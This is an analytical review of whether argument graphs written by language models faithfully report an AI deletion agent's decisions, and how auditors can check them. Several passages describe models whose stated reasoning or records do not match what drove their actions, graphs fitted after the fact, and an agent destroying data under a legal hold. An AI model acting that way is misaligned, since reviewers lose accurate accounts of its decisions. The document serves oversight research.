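People took roughly half a minute longer to check a ten-line explanation than a two-line one. Accuracy fell only slightly as explanations became longer, though this trend was statistically significant in the medical version.

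Compliance staff may not achieve the same accuracy. Narayanan and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed and removed those who were careless during practice. They suggest that this is why greater difficulty led to longer response times instead of more mistakes. A reviewer with many files and a deadline may put speed first. The experiments also used at most ten lines, so they cannot show how well people would check a graph of eighty arguments.

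The researchers had expected a separate definition of a new concept to save time, and the result surprised them. Argument graphs tend to separate information in the same way. "The release is valid" may be one argument, with the signature, the signatory's authority and the hold number in others. Each point is then easier to attack individually, but a reviewer has to put the points back together. A record could put the facts behind C in a single entry and expand it only where someone has raised an objection.

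This study is the strongest evidence here that people can catch errors when given an explanation, but all the errors were ones that recomputing the decision would find. Participants could not question the inputs, such as whether the alien really disliked spinach. A company can use a script to recompute decisions, so the experiment tested people on the errors a company least needs them to find.

### When an explanation makes checking easier

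*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people decide whether an AI system's advice is right only to the extent that they help people verify it. The paper uses a maze as an example. If an AI system merely claims that there is a way through, a person has to solve the maze or trust the claim. If the system draws the path, anyone can check whether it crosses a wall.

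They compare 29 results from earlier studies by asking whether the person and the AI system together did better than either did alone:

| Explanation, as Fok and Weld classify it | Results | Better together? |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people verify the answer | 5 | Yes, in all five |
| Does not help people verify it | 21 | No |
| Does not help people verify it | 3 | Yes, but also without the explanation |

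The first row includes mazes and trivia questions. The second includes predictions of reoffending, fraud detection, and a task in which people checked compliance with kitchen policies. In the kitchen task, the explanations showed which features had influenced the system.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the classification themselves, knowing how the studies had turned out. There are also only five positive results, and solving mazes differs from predicting reoffending in many ways besides the explanation. The theory needs a test that keeps the task the same and varies only whether verification is possible.

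Parts of the deletion record would pass their test. A reviewer can use the numbers beside the arguments to verify the recorded statuses, and can follow a link to the release notice to compare its number with the hold's. Both checks are like tracing the path drawn through the maze. But no single path can prove that a maze has no way through, and the claim that no second hold exists poses the same problem. The agent can list where it searched, but the reviewer has to repeat or extend the search to find out whether it missed anything.

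Fok and Weld limit their argument to people who make decisions with AI advice, and accept that explanations may have other uses, such as auditing and finding faults in a model. This limit matters for their conclusion that the faithfulness of an explanation is largely irrelevant. Someone who wants to get out of a maze doesn't care how the system found the path, but an auditor cares how the agent decided, because a clean-up script that deleted the right profile by chance may delete the wrong one next time.

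#### Agreement that looks like understanding

An explanation can improve results by persuading people to agree with the system. Suppose the system is right in 90% of cases and people alone are right in 70%. Any text that makes people agree with the system more often will tend to raise their score, even if it is nonsense. Fok and Weld point out that in the earlier studies where explanations improved people's decisions, the system was usually much better than the people, and people using it never did better than the system alone. This makes it impossible to tell whether people checked the advice or merely followed it.

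Some studies have reported that the mere presence of an explanation increased trust, in one case regardless of its quality. One possible reason is that people do not engage with the content. Anchoring is another problem, because people who see the system's answer and reasons before forming their own view may stay too close to that answer.

Narayanan and colleagues cite a 2015 study of clinical software by Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but also made users rely on the software too much. Short or missing explanations avoided over-reliance but lowered trust. Giving reviewers a full dispute tree might therefore make them rely on it too much. However, the tree also contains objections, and in the experiments on reinstatement, an objection left people a little less confident even after it had been answered. It is unclear which effect would be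 stronger for a reviewer with a long and tidy tree.

*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) aims to avoid the problem by first showing people several options with the evidence for and against each, instead of a recommendation with reasons. The system then uses a weighted argument graph to compute the strength of each option. In the paper's medical example, antiviral drugs and antibiotics both score 0.40 and a bronchodilator scores 0.31. The doctor can challenge any piece of evidence or its weight.

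This is a position paper without a user study, so it offers no evidence that the approach reduces over-reliance. The scores may anchor reviewers' judgments, although Yin and colleagues do not intend them as a final decision. The scores also depend on the starting weights, which are all set to 0.5 in the example. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether existing scoring methods keep the ranking stable when these weights change slightly.

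Although an auditor reviews a decision after it has been made, the software can still delay showing the outcome. It could first show the policies, the hold register and the release notice, and ask the auditor to list every reason for keeping the profile. It would then show the graph and the outcome, and the auditor would start by examining any listed reason that is missing from the graph. Each review would take longer, so a company might reserve the procedure for decisions that are hard to reverse.

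### A trial with planted errors

None of these studies gave compliance staff argument graphs with errors planted in them. Some research on argumentative explanations involves no readers. In *Everyday Argumentative Explanations for AI*, van Lente (2022) reports an average fidelity of 0.95 for a method of explaining machine-learning predictions. Fidelity measures how closely an explanation agrees with the model, and a program can compute it without human readers. *ARGORA* (2026), which builds argument graphs from discussions among several language models, leaves evaluating its explanations with people to future work.

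A trial could settle the question fairly directly. The participants should be people who review retention decisions or legal holds as part of their job. Each would receive a set of files on completed deletions and would have to approve the deletion or describe what was wrong with it. All participants would have access to the same policies, registers and case documents, but they would work with one of four explanations:

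- no explanation, only the outcome
- an empty one: "The agent reviewed the applicable policies and deleted the profile"
- a prose explanation with every argument, source and priority from the graph
- the argument graph, with its attacks and computed statuses

The empty explanation would show how much of any increase in trust comes simply from having a text to read. The prose version has to contain the same facts as the graph, or the trial would repeat the weakness of the Roomie experiment, in which the groups differed in what they had learned as well as in how they had learned it.

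The planted errors should cover all three checks:

| Planted error | What the reviewer has to notice | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The record marks A as accepted although its attacker B is accepted too | The status does not follow from the attacks | Recomputation |
| The deletion rule ranks above the hold rule, but the hold has ended, so the outcome is right | The ranking contradicts the document that authorizes it | Source check |
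| The release notice concerns LH-0471 | The number does not match LH-0417 | Source check |
| The register contains a second live hold | The graph has no argument about it | Source check, for omissions |
| The log dates the deletion to 14:02 and the graph to 14:05 | The agent may have written the graph to fit the action | Faithfulness |

The first and last errors in the table need some adaptation for the groups without a graph. For example, the outcome can contradict the reasons in the prose version, but an empty explanation contains nothing to recompute. The two middle errors depend on case documents, so all four groups can be compared directly on them.

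About half of the files should contain no error, so that a reviewer who objects to everything gains no advantage. An objection should count as a catch only if it identifies the planted error. A reviewer who rejects the file with the misread notice because the customer's e-mail looks suspicious has made the right decision by luck. The trial should also record how long each reviewer spent, which documents they opened, and how confident they were. High confidence in a faulty file would be direct evidence of over-reliance.

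#### How many reviewers it would take

Suppose reviewers with the prose version find half of the planted errors, and the researchers want to detect an improvement to 70% with the graph. With the usual statistical thresholds (5% significance and 80% power), they need about 93 independent judgments of faulty files in each group. Several judgments by the same person are not independent, because some people are more careful than others. If each reviewer judges four faulty files and the correlation between one person's results is 0.2, the number of judgments needed is multiplied by 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, giving about 149 per group. That requires 38 reviewers per group, or 152 across all four groups.

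This is far more than the 8 physicians or the 12 readers of nurse schedules, but several companies could manage it together. Testing whether the graph helps with one particular type of error would take more reviewers, because each would see only one or two examples of it.

#### Making the test realistic

Participants who know that half of the files may be faulty will search harder than on an ordinary working day. A second stage could therefore mix a few faulty files into the normal workload of staff who have agreed to take part. The files would describe invented customers, so a missed error could not destroy real evidence. If the graph helped only in the first stage, it would be more useful for special investigations than for routine approvals.

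Reviewers may also do badly the first time they see an argument graph because the notation is new, so the trial should include a short course and test the same people again after some weeks of use. A safety case is a structured argument, often drawn as a diagram, that a system is safe enough to operate. Engineers who review safety cases would be a useful comparison group because they already have experience with graphical arguments. If they benefit from the graph and compliance staff don't, the company has to decide whether the graph is worth the cost of training, given that everyone can already read a well-written prose record.

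A company making that choice should look at the results for each type of error separately. A graph might help people notice wrong statuses but also make them less likely to look for a second hold, because it looks tidy. An average over all errors would hide this loss.

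## Whether a graph written by a language model reports the real decision

A company that wants an argument graph for every deletion will probably have a language model write it, because paying people to write thousands would cost too much. The model can produce arguments A to E in a few seconds, with attacks and sources, whether or not they affected what the agent did. To check whether the graph is faithful, a reviewer has to look at how the system used it.

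### Where the graph enters the decision

Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, describe systems that combine language models with argument graphs as a sequence of four stages:

1. Build the arguments and the relations between them.
2. Assess them, for example by giving each argument a score or by ranking the sources.
3. Apply a semantics to compute which arguments stand, or how strongly.
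4. Decide, using either a fixed rule or a language model.

A language model normally does most of the work in the first two stages. The systems differ in what happens next:

- **The graph computes the decision.** A program calculates the strength of "delete the profile", and the agent deletes it if the strength is at least 0.5.
- **The graph informs a model that then decides.** A program works out which arguments stand, but a language model reads the result together with the case file and chooses what to do.
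- **The graph comes after the decision.** The agent decides in some other way, and a model or a program then draws a graph to explain it.

A graph is faithful by construction only if it computes the decision, and even then the guarantee covers only what happens after the graph is finished. If the model gave the legal hold a score of 0.6, the program used 0.6, but the record doesn't show why the model didn't choose 0.9. The model may also have favoured deletion before it wrote any arguments. Han and colleagues cite research that found confirmation bias in language models when outside evidence conflicted with what the models had already learned.

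*Latent Debate* (2025) describes a graph that explains a neural network's decision but isn't used to make it. Each argument in the graph stands for one token (a word or part of a word) at one layer of the network, and has a strength between −1 and 1 for or against the answer. The graph may help researchers study how a true-or-false answer forms, but a reviewer would find no policy clauses in it.

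It is harder to tell whether the graphs in *ARGORA* report the real decision. The software uses weighted graphs to compute a winner among the answers of several language models. A separate language model acts as judge and picks its own winner after reading the answers and a summary of the discussion, but not the graphs. If the two winners differ and the judge's confidence is higher by a set margin, the software looks for a single attack or support whose removal would make the graphs produce the judge's winner. It adopts the judge's answer if the closer match to the judge outweighs the change to the other argument strengths.

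The edited graph passes recomputation, even though an arrow was removed from it only because of the judge's verdict. In the published benchmarks, these overrides changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point under the default semantics. *ARGORA* reports each override, but if a company kept only the final graph, its record would not show that the graph had been fitted to an outcome.

### Scores in place of accepted and rejected

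Most systems in which the graph computes the decision use weighted argument graphs, which contain supports as well as attacks. Each argument starts with a score between 0 and 1, which a formula turns into a strength. A common formula is DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate), which Rago and colleagues published in 2016.

The formula first combines all the attackers of an argument into one number. If their strengths are a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, the combined attack is

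a = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₙ).

The combined support s comes from the supporters in the same way, and either number is 0 if there are no arguments of that kind. For an argument with starting score v, the final strength is

- v + (1 − v)(s − a) if the support is at least as large as the attack
- v − v(a − s) if the attack is larger.

The program starts with the arguments that have no attackers or supporters, which keep their starting scores, and works towards the decision.

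Suppose a model gives "delete the profile" a starting score of 0.5. The customer's request supports deletion with a strength of 0.8, while the legal hold attacks it with 0.6 and the retention duty with 0.5. The combined attack is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, which equals the support, so deletion's strength stays at 0.50 and the agent deletes the profile. If the retention duty had a strength of 0.6 instead, the combined attack would be 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, deletion's strength would fall to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.48, and the agent would keep the profile.

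Anyone can check this arithmetic, but the scores are a model's estimates, and nothing in the retention policy determines whether the duty should score 0.5 or 0.6.

Repeating an argument can also change the outcome. If the hold is the only objection and has a strength of 0.6, the strength of deletion is 0.60 and the agent deletes the profile. If the model lists the same hold twice in different words, the strength of deletion falls to 0.48 and the agent keeps the profile. *ARGORA* filters out arguments whose wording is too similar, partly because repetition pushes strengths towards their limits.

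A weighted graph doesn't automatically preserve priorities either. Suppose the hold is live and scores 0.9. The request scores 0.8, and the model adds two arguments, that the account has been idle for two years (0.6) and that storage costs money (0.5). The combined support is 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.96, which gives the decision a strength of 0.53, so the agent destroys evidence. As in the nurse scheduling program, minor considerations together outweigh a major one. If the decision starts at 0.5, the company could prevent this by giving every live hold a fixed strength of 1 and keeping the combined support below 1. Checking for holds before the program computes any scores would be safer.

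### ArgEval builds one graph for many cases

ArgLLMs, which Freedman and colleagues introduced in 2025, use a language model to write and score arguments for and against a claim, and a formula then computes the result. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) lets users inspect and extend these argument graphs. One example graph contains the claim that Ukraine will join the EU before 2030 and six arguments, each for or against the claim or another argument. ArgRAG, also from 2025, builds its graphs from documents retrieved for each question. ArgLLMs and ArgRAG both judge one claim at a time and build a new graph for each case, so a correction made for one customer does not carry over to the next.

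Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, present a system called ArgEval that reuses its graphs. They tried it on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour:

1. A language model read the policy documents, here four clinical guidelines, and made an inventory of the options. It found 179 treatments, from which the researchers kept nine common ones.
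2. For each treatment, the model wrote a general weighted graph of arguments, scored them, and described when each applies.
3. The model turned each description into a formal condition. For example, one argument applies if the tumour involves an important functional area of the brain or if the patient scores below 50 on a scale of general health.
4. For each patient, the model extracted the relevant facts from a case description. A program then removed every argument whose condition was not met, along with the arguments below it, and computed the strength of each treatment.

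In a deletion system, the general graph for "delete" would contain the argument "a legal hold covers this customer", which applies only if the hold's status is "open". Suppose the model mistakes the notice for LH-0471 for a release of LH-0417 and enters "released". The program then correctly removes the argument, and the customer's graph doesn't mention a hold. The company therefore has to store the general graph and the extracted facts along with the graph for the individual case.

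#### Results on 360 invented patients

The test covered 360 invented patients and nine treatments, with 3,240 correct labels from rules that an oncologist helped develop. The best version of ArgEval matched 88.2% of the labels. The same two language models, when asked directly, matched 86.3% and 87.8%, and an adapted version of ArgLLMs matched between 82.2% and 86.8%.

ArgEval's scores ranged from 44.3% to 88.2% across 16 versions, eight for each language model. Choosing the best of 16 on the test data overstates how well the method performs. The spread comes from different settings, such as graph depth, so it doesn't show how much two builds with the same settings would differ.

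The measure is also lenient. A score from 0.5 to 1 matches "recommended", 0.25 to 0.75 matches "maybe recommended", and 0 to 0.5 matches "not recommended". If the end points count, a program that printed 0.5 for every treatment would match every label. Printing 0.5 every time would not help on the second measure, which compares the order of the treatments with the correct order. On that measure, the best version scored 0.977 out of 1, while the models asked directly scored 0.953 and 0.958.

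ArgEval takes less computation than questioning a language model directly because, once the general graphs exist, the model only has to extract facts. The ArgEval version that generated the most text still produced less than half as much as the less verbose of the two models questioned directly.

#### Correcting a shared argument

Dejl and colleagues then corrected a version that matched 80.1% of the labels, using its errors for one elderly patient. The version had ranked surgery and a long course of radiotherapy above a suitable drug for that patient.

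The graph for the long course already contained the right objection, that a shorter course usually suits elderly patients better, but the supporting arguments outweighed it. The researchers raised the scores of the objections slightly and lowered those of the supporting arguments until the strength fell just below 0.5. The graph for surgery also contained the right objections, but the model hadn't recognized that they applied to tumours in the thalamus, deep inside the brain. To correct this, the researchers clarified the descriptions of two facts that the model had to extract.

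Every later case uses the same general graphs and descriptions, so these changes raised the match for all patients to 87.8%, about 250 more matching labels. The gain depends on the test set. A third of the invented patients had a tumour in the thalamus, so clarifying those descriptions could affect 120 patients, and a hospital with fewer such patients would gain less.

An auditor should treat the two corrections differently. The clearer descriptions have a medical reason that someone can check. The new scores may also be medically sensible, but the researchers chose them because they produced the right answer for this patient. A company that changes a score should record the clause or decision that justifies the new number.

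Mistakes spread through shared arguments just as easily. Suppose an expired hold blocks a deletion, and an employee responds by lowering the score of the general hold argument from 1 to 0.6. The agent may then start deleting profiles that are under active holds. Before approving such a change, the company should rerun past cases with it and examine every decision that changes.

### How much the arguments contribute

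Han and colleagues tested several systems on 2,186 yes-or-no questions about debates, such as which side won or whether a reply changed someone's mind. Their method, Qnt-Arg, has a language model write arguments from each speaker's viewpoint and scores the arguments separately from their relations. It takes the decision's starting score from a "decision model", which returns a score for each possible answer without giving reasons.

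| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, one level of arguments | 65.69% |
| ArgLLM, two levels | 64.64% |
| Language model answers directly | 74.38% |
| Decision model answers directly | 76.99% |
| Qnt-Arg, two levels, neutral starting score of 0.5 | 74.75% |
| Qnt-Arg, two levels, starting score from the decision model | 78.41% |

An argument graph doesn't guarantee better decisions. ArgLLM scored almost ten points lower than the same language model answering directly, while Qnt-Arg scored 4.03 points higher. With a neutral starting score of 0.5, Qnt-Arg's lead shrinks to 0.37 points, or eight questions. The other 3.66 points come from replacing that score with the verdict of a model that has read the whole debate. The arguments add something to that verdict, because Qnt-Arg beats that model alone by 1.42 points, or 31 questions.

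Under the DF-QuAD formula, the decision depends heavily on the starting score. At 0.5, any surplus of attack over support leads to "no". At 0.9, the attack has to exceed the support by more than 0.44. Suppose the deletion agent starts at 0.9, the request scores 0.8, and a live hold scores the maximum of 1. The strength is 0.9 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.72, so the agent deletes the profile despite the hold.

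The debates show a similar pattern. When the decision model was at least 80% confident, the arguments changed only 58 of its roughly 1,270 answers, correcting 25 and making 33 wrong.

A record should therefore give the starting score, its source, and the outcome the graph would produce from a starting score of 0.5. If that outcome differs from the recorded one, the starting score changed the decision, and the record gives no reasons for that score.

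#### When a language model has the last word

Han and co-authors' other method, Qlt-Arg, checks claims against retrieved evidence. When two pieces of evidence contradict each other, the one with the higher credibility score attacks the other, and a program computes the grounded extension. A language model then gives the final answer. Its input is all the evidence, including the rejected pieces, along with the credibility scores and a list of what the program accepted.

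On one set of questions with conflicting evidence, the model answered 80.33% correctly with both the scores and the list, 78.23% with neither, and 76.72% with the list alone. For 73% of these questions, the program had accepted all the evidence, so the list didn't distinguish one piece from another. The graph influences the model, but a reviewer can't work out the model's answer from the graph.

Qlt-Arg also creates no attack when two contradictory pieces of evidence have the same credibility score. If the hold register and the legal department's e-mail contradict each other and score the same, the program can accept both. In ASPIC+, the two pieces of evidence would attack each other and the grounded semantics would leave the conflict undecided, which a compliance department needs to know.

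On the questions with conflicting evidence, methods that used a formula to compute the answer from a graph did worse than Qlt-Arg, with at most 69.51% correct. In the debates, however, the DF-QuAD formula got 78.41% correct, while a language model that decided the answer from the same arguments, relations, scores and starting score got 75.07%.

### Is a verifiable argument enough?

Cakar and Kristensson (2026), in *The Argument is the Explanation*, argue that people can trust an AI system without access to its inner workings. They point out that people can't inspect one another's brains, and that society manages by judging the arguments people give. They propose treating models the same way. Their software extracts arguments from text written by AI agents, works out which support or attack one another, and checks them against a list of facts.

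The extraction is quite accurate. On student essays, the best model reached an F1 score of 94.44 for individual words and 86.97 for the exact boundaries of arguments. (F1 combines the share of real items a program finds with the share of its findings that are correct, and a perfect score is 100.) For relations between arguments in short texts, the best model reached 81.

The software uses a much smaller model for relations. Its overall score is nearly as good, but it finds only 69.6% of the attacks. The deletion graph has four attacks, and the software would find all of them only 23% of the time if the same rate applied to company policies and each miss were independent. Missing C's attack on B would lead the program to recommend keeping the profile, and missing B's attack on A would remove the most serious objection from the dispute.

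Cakar and Kristensson's point holds for a source check, because whether a release notice covers LH-0417 doesn't depend on who or what claims that it does. But a good argument predicts how the agent will treat the next customer only if the agent acts on that argument. With employees, too, companies compare what they say about their work with what they did.

#### Written reasoning that the model did not use

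The comparison with people also assumes that a model's stated reasons have some connection to its answer. Dejl and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that models' written chains of thought can leave out factors that affected their answers. An argument graph might constrain the model more than free text does, because its form is stricter.

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested whether models rely on the checklists and other structured records they write. In one task, a model graded a chemistry answer by marking six to eight statements true or false, and the weights of the statements marked true determined the grade. The researchers then changed some of the marks and asked for the grade again. A model that relied on its checklist would have given the grade that followed from the new marks.

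Somov and co-authors tested twelve models on four tasks. They counted how often a model's answer fitted its own record, and how often its answers fitted the record both before and after an edit to it. On three of the tasks, the rate for fitting both was about 18 to 23 percentage points lower on average. In one task, models had to predict the output of short computer programs by tracing them step by step. The largest model, Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, gave an answer that fitted its own trace 74% of the time, but its answers fitted the trace both before and after the edit only 16% of the time. The researchers suggest that capable models work out the answer directly from the code rather than from the trace.

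The models also tended to follow edits that introduced a mistake more often than edits that corrected one. This is a problem for human oversight, because a reviewer may correct an entry in the agent's checklist without changing the decision.

The most effective change was having the model pass the record to a program that computed the answer, which brought the gap below three points in most cases. Telling the model that the record took precedence had small and inconsistent effects. Extra training on examples of following edited records worked better, though not on every task.

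Somov and colleagues tested open models of moderate size, not argument graphs or the strongest current systems, so their percentages don't apply to a deletion agent. Still, their results and the debate experiments both support a design in which a program computes the outcome from the graph and the language model cannot revise it. This design may be less accurate on some tasks, as with the conflicting evidence.

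### Translating written policy into rules

A program can apply a policy only after someone has translated it into formal rules. Koumi and Kakas (2026), in *LLM-COGNICA*, have a language model translate policies into a restricted form of English, which software then converts into arguments with priorities. For the deletion agent, two sentences might read:

- IF the customer requests deletion THEN delete the profile.
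- IF a legal hold covers the customer THEN ALWAYS keep the profile.

A sentence with ALWAYS outranks one without it, so this word gives the hold priority over the request. If the model omits it, the two rules are equally strong and the program reports a dilemma. If the model puts it in the first sentence instead, the agent will delete profiles under live holds.

The researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini translate 550 policies, then reviewed every translation by hand and corrected 203 of them (37%). The model often handled exceptions well but had trouble with ALWAYS conditions, which are stronger than ordinary ones. Of the policies that combined both kinds of condition, 91% needed correction. The model often failed to recognize that one rule was stronger when the text only implied it.

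Automatically comparing the wording before and after translation did little to identify which translations needed correction. Around 35–40% needed it, whether the texts were very similar or less so. This isn't surprising, since adding or removing one word can reverse a priority while barely changing the text.

Errors are easy to overlook even in plain English. In one example of the method, the original policy includes "All requests should be made via the helpdesk." The translation, "IF the request is via the helpdesk THEN accept request," turns a rule about where to send requests into a reason to grant them.

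Language models also wrote the 550 policies, more than half of which had only two or three sentences. Longer policies needed correction more often, so the result for a real retention schedule could be worse than 37%. A newer model might do better. Either way, compliance staff can read and correct a sentence of restricted English without learning a programming language.

Koumi and Kakas also compared their program with o3-mini on 80 cases that the translated policies left open, for instance because an important fact was unknown. The program answered "maybe" every time. o3-mini, given the same translated policies, answered "maybe" only 40% of the time, and 41% with more reasoning effort. "Maybe" is correct here by the program's own rules of reasoning, so this isn't an independent test of which was right. But an agent that answers yes or no when the policy leaves the matter open won't stop to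 ask a person.

### Tests a reviewer can run

A reviewer can look for evidence of faithfulness by testing the system that produced the graph. The tests should use copies of files so a failed test doesn't destroy the originals.

#### Change an argument and rerun

*ARGORA* measures the influence of an argument by removing its link to the rest of the graph and recomputing the result. For the first DF-QuAD example, this gives:

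| Argument removed | Strength of "delete" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | Delete |
| Customer's request | 0.10 | Keep |
| Legal hold | 0.65 | Delete |
| Retention duty | 0.60 | Delete |

More than one argument may have to be removed at a time, because one reason may make up for the loss of another. In one of Han and colleagues' debates, about drugs in sport, the graph correctly predicted that the side in favor had won, with a strength of 0.526. Removing two of the rebuttals lowered the strength to 0.492 and made the prediction wrong.

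These calculations show which arguments matter within the graph. To test whether the agent follows the graph, the reviewer has to give it an edited graph and compare its action with the one obtained by recomputing that graph. A reviewer could add a live hold to one case, remove a hold from another, and reverse a priority in a third. Some edits should leave the expected action unchanged, such as adding an argument about marketing data, because an agent that reacts to any change isn't following the graph.

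The rest of the case file should stay as it was. If someone removes the hold from the graph and the agent still keeps the profile because it read about the hold in the file, the graph didn't determine the action. This may be sensible, and a company may want its agent to stop when the graph and the file disagree. But the record must then show that the agent uses both.

A few successful tests are weak evidence. If the agent takes the expected action in all 60 of 60 independent tests, the reviewer can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 5% of similar cases. For the same confidence that it fails in fewer than 1%, the agent has to pass all of about 300 tests.

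#### Build the graph again

The reviewer can also have the model build the graph ten times from the same files and settings, and compare the arguments, attacks, scores and outcomes. If seven graphs lead to deletion and three to keeping the profile, the stored graph reflects chance as well as policy. For a system like ArgEval, the reviewer should rebuild the general graphs and, as a separate test, extract the facts of individual cases again.

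Small differences in the scores may change the outcome. In the first DF-QuAD example, suppose each of the three scores for and against deletion varies by up to 0.1 between builds, while the starting score stays at 0.5. The strength of "delete" can then range from 0.41 to 0.60. A company could require the agent to ask a person whenever this range includes the threshold.

Ten identical graphs can all be wrong, because the model may misread the same release notice each time. Many models also have a setting that makes their output nearly repeatable, which hides the uncertainty without reducing it. The company has to decide in advance how many times to build the graph and keep every version, or someone could rebuild it until it supports the preferred outcome.

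#### Compare the action with the computed outcome

The script that recomputes each outcome and compares it with the logged action should also check that the system saved the graph before it acted and that the deletion command refers to that version of the graph. Otherwise, the clean-up script from the first section could delete a profile that the graph also marked for deletion, and the recomputed outcome would match the logged action by coincidence.

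It is just as important for the reviewer to go through the list of all deleted profiles and look for any that have no graph. If the company starts only from its stored graphs, it will never find the profiles that the clean-up script deleted without one.
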